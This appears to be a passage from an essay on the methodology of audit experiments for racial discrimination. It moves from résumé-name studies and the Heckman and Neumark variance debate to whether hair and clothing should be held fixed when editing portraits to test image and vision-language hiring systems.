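Researchers who study employers faced many of these problems first. In some studies, trained testers apply for jobs in person. Two testers still differ in ways an employer may notice, no matter how carefully researchers match them by age, appearance and manner. Comparing photographs of two people has the same weakness. Written applications avoid this problem because the same application can be sent under either name.

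The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name typical of either white Americans, such as Emily Walsh, or African Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, an applicant with a white name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with an African-American name about 15. The gap was similar across occupations, industries and sizes of employer.

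Because the names were assigned at random, the study is strong evidence that they changed employers' decisions. Kohler-Hausmann accepts such studies as evidence of discrimination, but for a different reason. Most people agree that applicants with the same résumé deserve the same response, and the study shows that employers responded differently depending on the name.

What the names conveyed is less certain. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from them, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite other studies in which distinctively Black names led people to form beliefs about class and criminal records.

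The economist James Heckman made a more technical criticism, which Kohler-Hausmann mentions in a note. Members of one group may vary more than members of another in qualities that the researcher does not observe. Suppose an employer accepts anyone whose total qualities reach a bar, and the résumé alone falls 10 points short of it. The unobserved qualities average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 10 points in the first and 15 in the second. The employer will accept 16% of the first group and 25% of the second. If the résumé is instead 10 points above the bar, the figures are 84% and 75%. The employer applies the same rule to everyone but appears biased against the first group when the résumé is weak and against the second when it is strong. With written applications, employers' beliefs about how much applicants vary can have a similar effect.

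David Neumark, another economist, proposed a correction in 2012 that requires résumés of different quality. In this example, five extra points on the résumé are worth half a standard deviation in the first group and a third in the second. The researcher can estimate both figures from the acceptance rates. Their ratio is 1.5, so the second group's spread is 1.5 times as wide as the first's. The researcher can then calculate what gap would remain if the spreads were equal.

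Neumark's correction assumes that an improvement in the résumé is worth the same for both groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that better résumés raised callbacks more for applicants with white-sounding names. Employers may have thought that Black applicants varied more in unseen ways, or may have given them less credit for the same achievements. Kohler-Hausmann's diploma example would suggest the second explanation, but Neumark's method assumes that it is false.

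Editing a single photograph avoids part of Heckman's problem, because the two versions show the same person in the same setting. But the spread of scores still matters if the system returns only a decision. If an image editor produces more uneven results for one group, that group's scores will vary more, and the group may look favoured or disfavoured depending on where the cut-off is. If the system reports scores, the tester can compare their averages and spreads directly. Otherwise, the tester could borrow Neumark's idea by adding a second change, such as blur, at several strengths. This would again require assuming that blur affects both groups' scores equally.

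A vision-language model acting as a hiring manager is more like a human employer, since it may infer what the portrait and biography leave out. In the salary task with edited portraits, the models named an amount, and a wider spread in what they inferred would not by itself change the average amount. Heckman's criticism would apply again if the models had to decide whether to hire or reject an applicant.

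Another problem is that the decision-maker may never see the information the tester holds fixed. *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry in exposure to cues* considers a study in which researchers email legislators under Black or white names and mention the same political party each time, so that guesses about party cannot explain differences in the replies. All the legislators can see the name, but only those who open the email can see the party. Similarly, if a system crops a portrait to the face before scoring it, keeping the clothes the same has no effect on the score.

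### Whether to change the hair

Suppose a tester edits the skin and features of a Black woman with locs in a photograph until viewers see a white woman. The tester also has to decide whether to change her hair.

There is a good case for leaving hair unchanged when editing the face. Hair length was a confounder in *Gender Shades*, and hair would be one here too if it changed along with the face. But people also recognise race partly by hair. If a system gives lower scores to locs because of what it has learned about the people who wear them, a test that keeps the hair fixed misses part of the system's response to race.

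Some invented scores show how much the choice can matter.

| | Straight hair | Locs |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers see a white woman | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Viewers see a Black woman | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The gap is 0.04 if both women have straight hair, 0.12 if both have locs, and 0.18 if the white woman has straight hair and the Black woman has locs. To measure the effect of skin and features, a tester should hold the hair fixed and report the first two figures. The third figure describes this particular pair of women. To compare the groups as they usually appear, the tester also needs to know how common each hairstyle is. If 40% of the Black women and 5% of the white women in the relevant population wore locs and the rest had straight hair, the average gap would be about 0.09.

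Hair is a confounder if the question is about skin and facial features, but part of race if the question is about everything that leads people to see a woman as Black. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's 2024 paper gives the general rule that researchers should let a feature vary if they consider it part of perceived race, and hold it fixed otherwise. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that many researchers claim to measure the whole effect of perceived race but remove features they themselves consider part of it.

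American law has treated hairstyles both as separate from race and as part of it. In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected a claim of racial discrimination against a company that had withdrawn a job offer from a Black woman because she would not cut her dreadlocks. The court reasoned that a person can change a hairstyle but not their race. California's CROWN Act of 2019 defined race to include hair texture and styles such as braids and locks.

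Holding the hair fixed can also introduce a new difference. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of two men, one Black and one white, whom police arrest in the same poor, largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. A prosecutor may find the location unremarkable for the Black man but surprising for the white one. Similarly, locs are less common on white women than on Black women. If the system's training pictures included few white women with locs, its score for the edited portrait may partly reflect how unusual the combination is.

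Clothes raise the same question as hair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite an experiment in which people were more likely to categorise someone as white if the person wore high-status clothing. A tester who keeps a suit on every version of a portrait may therefore weaken the racial signal, and would need viewers' ratings to measure by how much.

Choosing what to hold fixed still does not settle whether a gap is unfair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a study which found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when their files showed the same alleged offences and number of earlier arrests. The researchers concluded that perceived race had little effect on the decisions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the same number of arrests may not mean the same thing if police have arrested Black people more readily than white people. Whether equal charging rates are fair then depends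 on how prosecutors ought to treat an arrest record, and we cannot learn that from the statistics.

For many image systems, the moral question does not depend on whether hair counts as part of race. Locs have no more to do with an applicant's conscientiousness than skin colour does, so software that lowers the score for either is at fault. Whether hair counts still affects the size of the racial gap that a tester reports, and possibly whether the law forbids lowering the score for locs.

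The FOCUS edits could change the hair but did not have to, so their results fall somewhere between the answers to the two questions. If a tester makes all four versions and publishes the average score for each, readers who disagree about hair can calculate the gap that interests them.
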